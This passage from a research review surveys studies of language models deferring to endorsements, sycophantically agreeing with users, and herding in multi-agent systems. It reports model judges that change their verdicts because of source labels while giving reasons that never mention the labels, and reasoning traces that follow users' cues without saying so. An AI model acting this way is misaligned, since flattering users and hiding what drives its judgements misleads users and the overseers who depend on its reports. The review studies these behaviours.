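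The effects of the source are harder to explain as a response to evidence. Models conformed more to scientists, but also to judges and police officers, whose jobs don't make them better at matching colours. They conformed less to children and chatbots. They also followed members of their own group more than outsiders, by up to almost 60%, even when the group was just a letter that the prompt had assigned. Most models conformed more when told that the others would see their answer, and this held across 100 pairs of differently worded prompts. Bito and colleagues had used only one sentence to make the same comparison in their fruit vote. These models seem to respond to social cues that carry no information about the colours, though they may again be imitating how people behave in groups.

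### Advice of unknown quality

A model that knows nothing about an adviser should rely mostly on what it can check. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) tested this in *Labels, Sources and Routes* with maps where a model had to find the location with the highest reward. Some prompts included a suggested route to a less rewarding place, with no information about the suggestion's source or quality. In one condition, the prompt also listed every path and reward, so the model could work out the best route on its own.

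Over 96 maps, the bad advice still cut Command A's success rate from 71% to 52% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 80% to 66%. The drop came from maps where the bad route and a good one began with different steps, on which success fell by 45 percentage points for Command A and 34 for GPT-4.1-mini. On maps where the two routes began the same way, the bad advice raised success by 7 points for both models, perhaps because its opening steps were sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are uninformative because most of its answers were cut off before it reached a destination.

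Source labels influenced models much less when the models could check an answer directly. In the same study, models rated the reliability of a fixed answer 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told they had written it than when told another model had. When asked to correct wrong answers, 34 model versions corrected every one under either label. The errors may have been too obvious for a small preference to matter, and harder questions would show whether the label can also keep a model from correcting a mistake.

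## What explanations and internal activity show about the cause

Most of the evidence so far comes from changes in models' answers, so the cause has to be inferred. The reasons a model writes reveal little about why it followed a cue. Its internal activity is more informative, but has mainly shown where a cue takes effect and which cues the model handles differently.

### Judges that don't mention the label

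In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. A line after the two texts attributed each to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. Each model returned the number of the better text and a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the model chose the first text when it had the more prestigious label.

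GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when its label was "expert" and the other's was "unknown", and 44% when the labels were reversed, a shift of 18 percentage points. The shift between "human" and "unknown" was 7 points for explanations and 14 for stories. The researchers conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. None of the judges' written reasons mentioned a label.

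The evidence for parts of that order is weak. The researchers tested the expert label only against "unknown", and only with GPT-4o judging explanations. The advantage of "language model" over "unknown" was 4 or 5 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. Gemini showed the opposite preference when judging stories. When the rival story had a human label, Gemini chose the "unknown" story in 47% of comparisons and the "language model" story in 39%.

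*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Both studies also tested labels that dated a text to 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o's results for source labels are almost the same as in the earlier study, so they add little independent support. The table shows two comparisons for stories. Shifts are in percentage points, and the acknowledgement rate is the percentage of written reasons that mention the label.

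| Judge | Shift to "human" over "language model" | Acknowledgement rate | Shift to "educated" over "uneducated" | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The judges mentioned labels more often when they compared factual explanations than when they compared stories. For explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's education in 58% of its reasons, and Qwen in 76%. Averaged over all judges and labels, the judges mentioned the label in 10% of their reasons for explanations and 2% for stories, although the labels shifted verdicts slightly more for stories.

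Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect, so the judges weren't responding to just any added line. This fits the view that they treat some labels as evidence of quality, since an educated author probably does explain science better on average. But developers may also have trained models to disregard gender and ethnicity, and some of the other shifts are harder to reconcile with the evidence account. For example, Claude-3-Haiku moved 71 points toward stories labelled 2025 over stories labelled 1950, though being recent doesn't make a story better.

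### Why silence doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a judge chooses the explanation labelled as an expert's and writes that it is "clearer and more accurate". If the judge weighed the label as evidence, it would have raised its estimate of the explanation's accuracy, and it might report that estimate without mentioning the label. If it had learned to defer, it could also have learned that people like reasons about quality. If the label made that choice more likely without any assessment, the judge would still have had to write something plausible when asked for a reason.

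The prompts also made the judge less likely to mention the endorsement. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the reason could not affect the choice. The prompts included instructions to consider correctness and clarity, and a judge that follows those instructions will describe its choice in those terms.

An explanation that mentions a label doesn't reliably show what caused the verdict. When comparing explanations, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma in 25%, but the labels shifted their verdicts by 3 points at most. In the bread example, GPT-4-Turbo could have appealed to "general consensus" because it treated the majority view as evidence or because it was repeating the prompt.

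Comparing the reasons a judge gives under different labels would reveal more than checking whether those reasons mention the label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes this comparison for judges of summaries. It keeps the texts fixed and hides the labels, shows them correctly, swaps them, replaces them with a placebo or reveals them only afterwards. It then measures how far both the verdicts and the written reasons shift toward the label. If a judge calls a summary thorough under one label and vague under another, the label has affected its reasons, even if it never mentions the label. This wouldn't show whether the judge had good grounds for the change.

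### What reasoning traces reveal

Reasoning models write out a trace before they answer, so the trace can influence the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested how often these traces state a decision to follow a user's preference. They gave 15 open models questions on contested subjects, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and information about the user's outlook. This information was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

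Gema and colleagues took the answers that followed the preference and measured the share whose traces contained a stated intention to tailor the answer to it. This measure is stricter than the acknowledgement rate, because a trace can contain a mention of the preference without a stated decision to act on it.

All 15 models stated the decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All 15 also stated it more often for summaries than for raw material. The share of answers that followed the preference varied much less, from 58% for summaries in the user's message to 43% for raw material from a tool.

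The researchers combine the two measures into a rate of silent following:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the cue and 60% of the traces for those answers state the decision to follow it, the rate of silent following is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. For every model, silent following was more common when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For several of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent following became more common for cues in the user's message.

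Disclosure rates for identical text therefore varied widely depending on where it appeared. Since moving the text can change the rate, a low rate isn't a reliable sign of copying, nor is a high rate a reliable sign of deliberate flattery. Judges may be especially likely to leave out endorsements that reach them through search results or another program.

When a model writes in its trace that it will tailor its answer to the user, this is some evidence that models try to please. But Gema and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't test whether the stated decision produced the answer. Some of the preferences also concerned how much the user knew about a subject, and adapting an answer to a beginner is often helpful rather than sycophantic.

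Resampling can test whether a particular sentence affects the answer. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user shared some uncertainty or a personal story, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that the model usually got right on its own. They cut the reasoning trace at each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times:

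importance of a sentence = share correct when resuming before it − share correct when resuming after it

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.6. The researchers call a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one trace, a model was reasoning correctly about what happens at the edges of tectonic plates. It then mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed the village of the user's grandmother, and began to favour the user's answer, which was tidal waves and sedimentation.

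This is much better evidence than a written reason because the sentence demonstrably changed where the reasoning led, but the cause is still ambiguous. The model may have deferred to the user out of apparent sympathy, or it may have wrongly treated the story as a clue, since earthquakes at plate boundaries do cause tsunamis.

Duszenko and colleagues conclude that agreement builds up during reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity to predict whether a response would be sycophantic. At the end of the prompt, the probes were 55% to 68% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. At the anchor sentence, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Since accuracy reached 68% before reasoning started, some of the tendency may already be present by then.

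The idea that a single sentence commits the model also calls for some caution. The importance scores in a trace can't add up to more than 1, so a trace can have more than two anchors only if the model recovers in between. The 509 traces from the Llama model contained 1,462 sycophantic anchors, almost three per trace, so this model must often have gone back and forth.

### Following an answer through the layers

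A language model's final step turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer. The result shows only roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there, because developers don't train the earlier layers to be read this way.

Activation patching tests cause and effect. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, saves the vector at a chosen layer in one run and inserts it into the other run. If the answer changes, the inserted vector contained enough information to change it.

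In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues used both methods to study models' agreement with users. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters each multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a wrong claim such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, and every model did so at least 46.6% of the time. Two of them, OPT and Pythia, are base models, so preference training can't be the only source of this agreement.

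At each layer, the researchers scored every option from its logit *l*:

score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead on a scale from 0 (the weakest option) to 1 (the leading option), whether or not the user had given an opinion. The two cases separated at around layers 16 to 19 of 32, when the model came to favour the user's answer if the user had given an opinion and the right answer otherwise. The model's overall predictions under the two prompts diverged sharply only in later layers.

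Wang, Li and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding what the model had learned. But they found that the right answer never gained a strong lead when an opinion was present, so there may have been no settled answer to override. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) report something closer to an override in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, where three small models answering medical questions lost their representation of the right answer in a late layer. Neither pattern shows why the models followed the opinion. A model that sensibly treated a good doctor's opinion as evidence would also end up with a weaker preference for its own answer.

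The patching results are less informative than they look. Inserting the vector from the plain prompt cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the opposite swap raised it to 47%. But the researchers made these swaps at layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so swapping the vectors is close to swapping the answers.

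Agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else with "they believe". Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to grammatical person. But the change in wording also changes whose opinion it is, and a model trained to please the user would also agree more with the user's own opinion. Having users describe their own opinions in the third person would separate the two explanations.

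### Why claimed expertise had so little effect

In the same study, whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed each model's agreement by at most 4.4 points. If models treated endorsements as evidence, we would expect a larger effect. The result also conflicts with the large expert effects in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit.

It also conflicts with the results of Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026). *Who Endorsed It?* tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine, adding a line such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B" after each question. On one set of medical questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, by 9.3 when a chief resident did, and by 35.6 when a board-certified physician did.

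When the first-year student endorsed the *right* answer, the same model's accuracy fell by 12.7 points, and two Gemma models' accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points. These models seem to have moved away from answers that a student endorsed. Copying can't explain this shift, and the shift isn't a sensible use of evidence either, because a medical student should do better than chance.

Several differences in design might explain the conflict:

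- In Wang, Li and colleagues' main test, the users vouched for themselves. Anyone can claim to be an expert, whereas a prompt that reports a physician's opinion seems to vouch for the physician. This can't be the whole explanation, because their third-person versions also produced similar internal activity at all levels of expertise.
- The opinion came before the question, while Mammen and colleagues put theirs after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the beginning to the end raised deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. That is too little to explain a difference of more than 30 points between a student and a physician, but a late claim may also make its source more noticeable.
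- Some models already agreed so often with a bare opinion, up to 95% of the time, that expertise had little room to increase agreement.
- The descriptions were vaguer. "A capable in econometrics" is an odd phrase, and it gives less reason for trust than board certification.

The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Joswin and colleagues found a graded response to authority in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Wang, Li and colleagues examined most closely. Newer judges also respond to expertise. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies judges that inspect the work of AI agents, a claim about the verdict had the most effect when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from an earlier model judge. The judges were also swayed far more by being told that a fault was present than by being asked to check for it. This is consistent with the judges treating the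 claim as information, but also with copying, since a request to check gives them no verdict to copy.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that they got this result because models don't represent expertise internally. The vectors for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997. But a later comparison of sources and users showed that small differences between vectors can matter a great deal.

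### Three modes of sycophancy in one model

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether agreement that looks the same from outside can have different forms inside a model. They presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B and instructed it to play three agreeable characters, one who agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. To isolate the change each character produced, they subtracted the model's neutral activity in the same situation.

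From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier could tell the three modes apart perfectly. They were harder to distinguish in the text. A model judge reading the responses picked the right one of five conditions 57.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. It recognised approval-seeking 72% of the time but conflict avoidance only 18.7%.

The perfect separation is unsurprising because the model had read a different instruction for each character. Bito and colleagues' comparison of ballots and peers' knowledge has the same weakness. To address it, Jain and colleagues also used situations that created the pressure without assigning a character. The classifier still reached 96.7% accuracy, but these situations also differed in their wording. Testing classifiers across the two kinds of prompt gave better evidence. After a correction for the general difference between the two kinds, a classifier trained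 on one reached up to 81.7% accuracy on the other, which suggests that some of what distinguishes the modes is common to both kinds of prompt.

A classifier can also detect information that the model doesn't use, so Jain and colleagues tested whether the patterns they had found affect behaviour. Adding the patterns to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them when the model was already playing a character had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. The patterns can therefore produce most of the change for approval-seeking and warmth, but the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on them, perhaps because the model holds the same information elsewhere.

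The study also found that the model's neutral activity was closest to conflict avoidance in 84.7% of cases. Jain and colleagues suggest that preference training may have caused this, but they didn't test a base model. They say they haven't shown that the modes are psychologically real. The modes' names come from the instructions, and the vectors don't show that the model fears conflict or wants approval.

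### Separating sources from users

The three explanations would be easier to test if deference to an outside source and agreement with the user had separate internal causes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) had already separated sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise by strengthening or weakening each independently.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. In seven of eight models, the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers to trivia questions, and in most models it had more effect than the user. For each kind of endorsement, they calculated the direction of the average change in the model's internal activity, then removed that direction while the model answered. The table shows how much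 this changed the rate at which models followed the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When the source endorsed | When the user endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

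The source and user directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, but removing one had very different effects from removing the other, so the similar vectors in Wang, Li and colleagues' study don't prove that a model ignores expertise. However, the effects weren't fully separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, the researchers couldn't distinguish the source's effect from that of the model's general assistant persona.

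Following endorsements and giving in to users also seem to share a component. Kumar and Chopra took a direction fitted to endorsements by sources and added it to models' internal activity during conversations in which a user kept repeating a false claim. GPT-OSS then gave in 91% of the time instead of 39%, and Qwen3.5 gave in 63% of the time instead of 45%. The effects in three other models were too small to be sure of.

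Removing the user direction reduced deference to sources by at most 11 points. This is evidence against the view that models follow outside sources only to please the user, because the reduction should then have been large. The shared component could still reflect a general habit of accepting endorsements. Some of the separation may also reflect how certain each one sounded, since the source was "verified" while the user was only "pretty sure".

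A direction is more convincing when it works on prompts very different from those used to find it. Mammen and colleagues found theirs by comparing correct answers written in the style of a professor with correct answers in the style of a school pupil. The answers didn't mention who had written them. Subtracting that direction made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. Some general representation of expertise therefore seems to affect how far the models follow an endorsement, although the researchers don't report the effect of subtracting a random direction of the same size.

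A model that estimates reliability would need a representation like this, but so would a model that defers to status. Researchers could tell them apart by using this method while varying the endorser's stated accuracy. If the direction tracks reliability, describing an endorser as right 90% of the time should move the model's internal activity further along it than describing the same endorser as right 20% of the time. A judge's or police officer's opinion about matching colours, which Bellina and colleagues found models follow, should hardly move it.

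## What happens when models see each other's endorsements

In most of the experiments so far, researchers invented the endorsement. When models see each other's verdicts, they produce the endorsements themselves, and if the first few happen to choose a poor option, later ones may follow. A large group should eventually abandon that option if its models treat popularity as evidence and also examine the options, whereas the option should stay ahead if they only copy. Recovery therefore seems to be a good test of whether models learn from popularity, though failure to recover doesn't prove that they only copy, because models that reason sensibly can also get stuck on a poor option.

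### How sensible people come to ignore their own evidence

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone arrives, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she chooses A for its slight initial advantage. She would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. Everyone ends up at A, although the tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

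Economists call this an information cascade. It begins when people's choices no longer depend on their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often it leads a group astray. Suppose people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees what the others chose but not their signals:

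1. Ann's signal is good, so she adopts. Her choice reveals her signal and raises the odds that the thing is good to 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1.
2. Bob adopts too. He would certainly do so with a good signal, and would toss a coin with a bad one, because it would cancel out Ann's. His choice therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.85 / 0.65, which brings them to 3.05 to 1.
3. Carol's signal is bad, which lowers the odds to 1.31 to 1. She is still 57% confident that the thing is good, so she adopts against her own evidence.

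Carol would have adopted with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from her and faces the same decision. After 100 adoptions the odds are still 3.05 to 1, which justifies 75% confidence, however impressive the crowd looks. The chance that a long sequence settles on the right choice is:

P(correct) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

When each signal is 70% accurate, the group is right 75% of the time, barely more often than one person deciding alone. If people could see each other's signals, the group would become almost certain of the right answer.

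Everyone in this sequence is weighing evidence, not copying blindly or trying to please anyone. A group of models that herds, even on a bad option, may be doing the same. The theory predicts that such herds are fragile, because one more bad signal, announced to everybody, would lead the next person with a bad signal to reject the option.

Herding looks less reasonable when people overlook that earlier choices were themselves imitations. In *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own evidence. They count the first few signals repeatedly, and can become fully confident in a wrong choice even where rational people would never herd on one. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that rational people should usually imitate only to a limited extent, because earlier imitation makes a crowd's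 behaviour redundant as evidence. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested made a similar mistake with repeated tables.

### Why human crowds often recover

People in experiments herd less than the theory predicts. In *Self-correcting information cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues asked long sequences of people to guess which of two states of the world was true. Each person saw the earlier guesses and had weak private evidence. Wrong cascades formed, but they soon broke up and usually gave way to the right answer. Participants gave their own evidence more weight than they should have, which made their own guesses less accurate but gave later participants new information.

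According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019), a group keeps favoring the worse of two options only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group did. If the percentage of each later group that chooses it is the average of that 15% and the share of all earlier people who chose it, 55% of the second group will choose it. With groups of equal size, the overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group will choose it, and the overall share keeps falling.

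By this standard, Asch's students could not have sustained a wrong answer, because they followed a unanimous group in only 37% of their responses. Some of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested gave the wrong answer almost every time when the group was unanimously wrong. A group of such models could stay wrong, at least while it was nearly unanimous.

The Music Lab is the best-known experiment on popularity in a whole market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed 14,341 participants the same 48 songs by unknown bands and let them listen and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices, and each song's share of their downloads measured its appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants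 in that world had downloaded each song.

The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them by number of downloads. In both, showing download counts made the popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict, since different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly.

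Van de Rijt later split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' appeal. The rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from the earlier half to the later in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first version, it rose on average from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 he would have expected from the same number of listeners choosing without seeing download counts. In the second, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, so it recovered less fully when popular songs were also listed first.

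Popularity may have helped the listeners recover. They could try only a few of the 48 songs, and van de Rijt suggests that many early listeners missed the best ones. Later listeners tried songs that others had downloaded, and these tended to be better, so popularity was useful evidence of quality.

Even deliberately false counts didn't fully determine which songs became popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking partway through, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But when van de Rijt compared each promoted song with the better song it had traded places with, the better song regained ground in every pair. The experiment ended before all the better songs had recovered.

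### A music market for language models

In October 2026, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues) repeated this design with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent was one run of a model, with its own age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned their reputation in training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics.

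Each agent first chose four titles from the full list. It then read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one to others. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn. For each model there were three conditions:

- One independent world, where 1,440 agents saw no counts and the titles appeared in random order.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents each that showed the counts but kept the order random.
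- Eight worlds of 720 agents each that showed the counts and listed the most recommended songs first.

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a world's recommendations with those of the independent world. If p_w(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in world w, and p_ind(i) is its share in the independent world, then:

D = Σ p_w(i) · log[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count so that a song with none would not make the divergence infinite. A divergence of 0 means the counts changed nothing. With counts and ordering, the average divergence across models was 1.19. If all 48 songs had been equally popular in the independent world, this would be roughly the effect of 15 of them taking every recommendation.

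The second measure, unpredictability, compares the eight worlds with each other. For each song, it takes the average difference in share over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averages this over the K = 48 songs:

u_i = average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k

U = (1/K) Σ u_i

For the eight models that don't reason before answering, U averaged 0.029 with counts and ordering, compared with 0.003 between random halves of the independent world. These numbers look small because each is an average over 48 songs. Making one ordered world match another would require reassigning about 70% of its recommendations, compared with about 7% for the two independent halves.

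Counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. The average divergence was about nine times the human level with counts alone and about four times with both counts and ordering. The gap narrowed mainly because ordering affected people so strongly. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman found that a song's position had twice the impact of social influence. Most of the models in the new study chose about equally from all parts of a randomly ordered list, whereas people strongly favoured the top. The ordered comparison may therefore understate how much more the models responded to popularity itself than people did.

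The table shows how well a song's appeal and its early popularity predicted its final success. "Appeal" is the correlation between a song's share in the worlds with counts and its share in the independent world. "First 30" is the correlation between a song's share among a world's first 30 agents and its share among all later agents. The score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, and an asterisk marks reasoning models.

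| Population | Score | Appeal, counts only | First 30, counts only | Appeal, ordered | First 30, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6* | 48 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash* | 39 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5* | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
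| DeepSeek-R1* | 19 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano* | 19 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

When people saw counts alone, the choices of the first 30 barely predicted what later people would download. For every model except GPT-5, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later success better than appeal did. For Gemma 3 4B with ordering, those early choices almost completely determined the outcome.

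A high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't always mean that they influenced the rest. The agents in each population shared one model, and their independent choices were already more concentrated on a few songs than people's were. The early choices would have predicted later ones to some extent even if the agents had seen no counts. A high correlation with early agents and a low correlation with appeal, as in the smaller Gemma models and Qwen, are together much better evidence of a cascade.

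### Did the models' choices recover?

Hashemi and colleagues used van de Rijt's method to look for recovery. Among the models, the correlation with appeal rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when items were ordered.

This lack of change is unsurprising for GPT-5, whose recommendations stayed close to its independent choices throughout and so needed little correction. Gemma 3 4B could have recovered much more, but its final correlation was only 0.12. The worlds stopped after 720 agents, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer run might have shown some recovery.

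Repeated text probably doesn't explain the cases where models failed to recover. Each title appeared once in the list whether its count was 0 or 500, so the models must have responded to the number or the order. Sycophancy also explains these cases poorly, since no user expressed an opinion. A model could still have learned that popular things usually get recommended, and continued that pattern without judging the songs.

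The agents had some reason to treat the counts as evidence. An agent had to choose four songs from titles alone, and a count was probably the best clue to which lyrics were worth reading. It then decided whether to recommend a song to others, and other agents' approval is relevant to that decision. The prompt also didn't mention that earlier agents had seen the counts, so an agent had no way to know that 200 recommendations weren't 200 independent opinions.

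The limit of four songs contributed to the herding, because a song that no agent reads can't get a recommendation. When the researchers let agents choose 12 songs, average divergence with ordering fell from 1.19 to 0.75. It fell for every model, but the differences between models remained. Lowering the randomness setting did not reduce the herding.

The counts were visible both when agents chose titles and when they judged lyrics, so the experiment can't show which stage mattered more. If the counts were hidden at the second stage and herding persisted, agents would mostly have been using popularity to decide what to read. If herding largely disappeared, the counts must have been changing how agents judged lyrics they had already read, which is closer to what happens when a model acts as a judge. Popularity came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but this doesn't show whether the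 model used it as evidence.

Recovery is also an imperfect test of learning when there is no right answer. Appeal here means only what the same model would have recommended without seeing counts, and agents had no reward for accuracy. A population that failed to recover had moved away from the model's own preferences, which isn't necessarily an error. The test would be stronger with programs or factual answers, where a popular choice can be incorrect.

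The comparison with people is even rougher. People listened to the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while agents read lyrics, chose exactly four and made recommendations. In the version without ordering, people saw the songs in a grid, while agents always saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and call for a human experiment with the same materials. Until someone runs one, the ninefold difference can't be attributed to models being more easily influenced than people.

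### Do more capable models herd less?

The comparison between models is more reliable because they all had the same songs and prompts. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ordering. Models that scored higher on the ability index also tended to diverge less (the rank correlation was −0.55 with counts alone and −0.85 with ordering).

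These correlations don't show that ability protects against herding. With only 13 models, the researchers couldn't separate ability from reasoning, size or training. There were also clear exceptions. GPT-5 nano herded more than the other reasoning models, while Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning, stayed about as close to its independent choices as DeepSeek-R1 did. The reasoning models also had more concentrated preferences before they saw any counts. Like the assistants that Yao and colleagues studied, they may have changed fewer choices because they favoured their own by a larger margin, rather than because they judged popularity better.

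*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite pattern in pipelines where agents assess applications in turn. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to larger models giving reasons that sound authoritative. The music experiment included no such reasons.

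Near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of a cascade on its own, though. Capable models that read the same application might reach the same decision, and make the same mistakes, without seeing each other's answers. The failure to correct errors is more worrying, but interpreting it also requires a comparison with agents that decide alone. Stronger models probably follow bare endorsement counts less, but it is still unclear whether they also resist each other's arguments.

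### When one judge sees another's score

Automated evaluation can create the same feedback when developers show one model's verdict to the next. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 corrected fewer mistakes when it saw even one earlier label. In a longer chain, each judge that follows the previous verdict adds to an apparent consensus.

Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. If they vote separately, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they vote in turn and sensibly take earlier verdicts into account, as in the sequence with Ann, Bob and Carol, the last judge is right only about 75% of the time. Yet judges who vote in turn will usually agree more than judges who vote separately. Real judges often share mistakes, so separate voting would improve accuracy less than this, but agreement among judges who vote in turn would still be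 weaker evidence than it appears.

The order of the judges matters too. In their review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues show that if the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone may immediately follow that person, so the group benefits from only one opinion. A developer who puts the strongest judge first and shows its verdict to weaker ones could get the same result.

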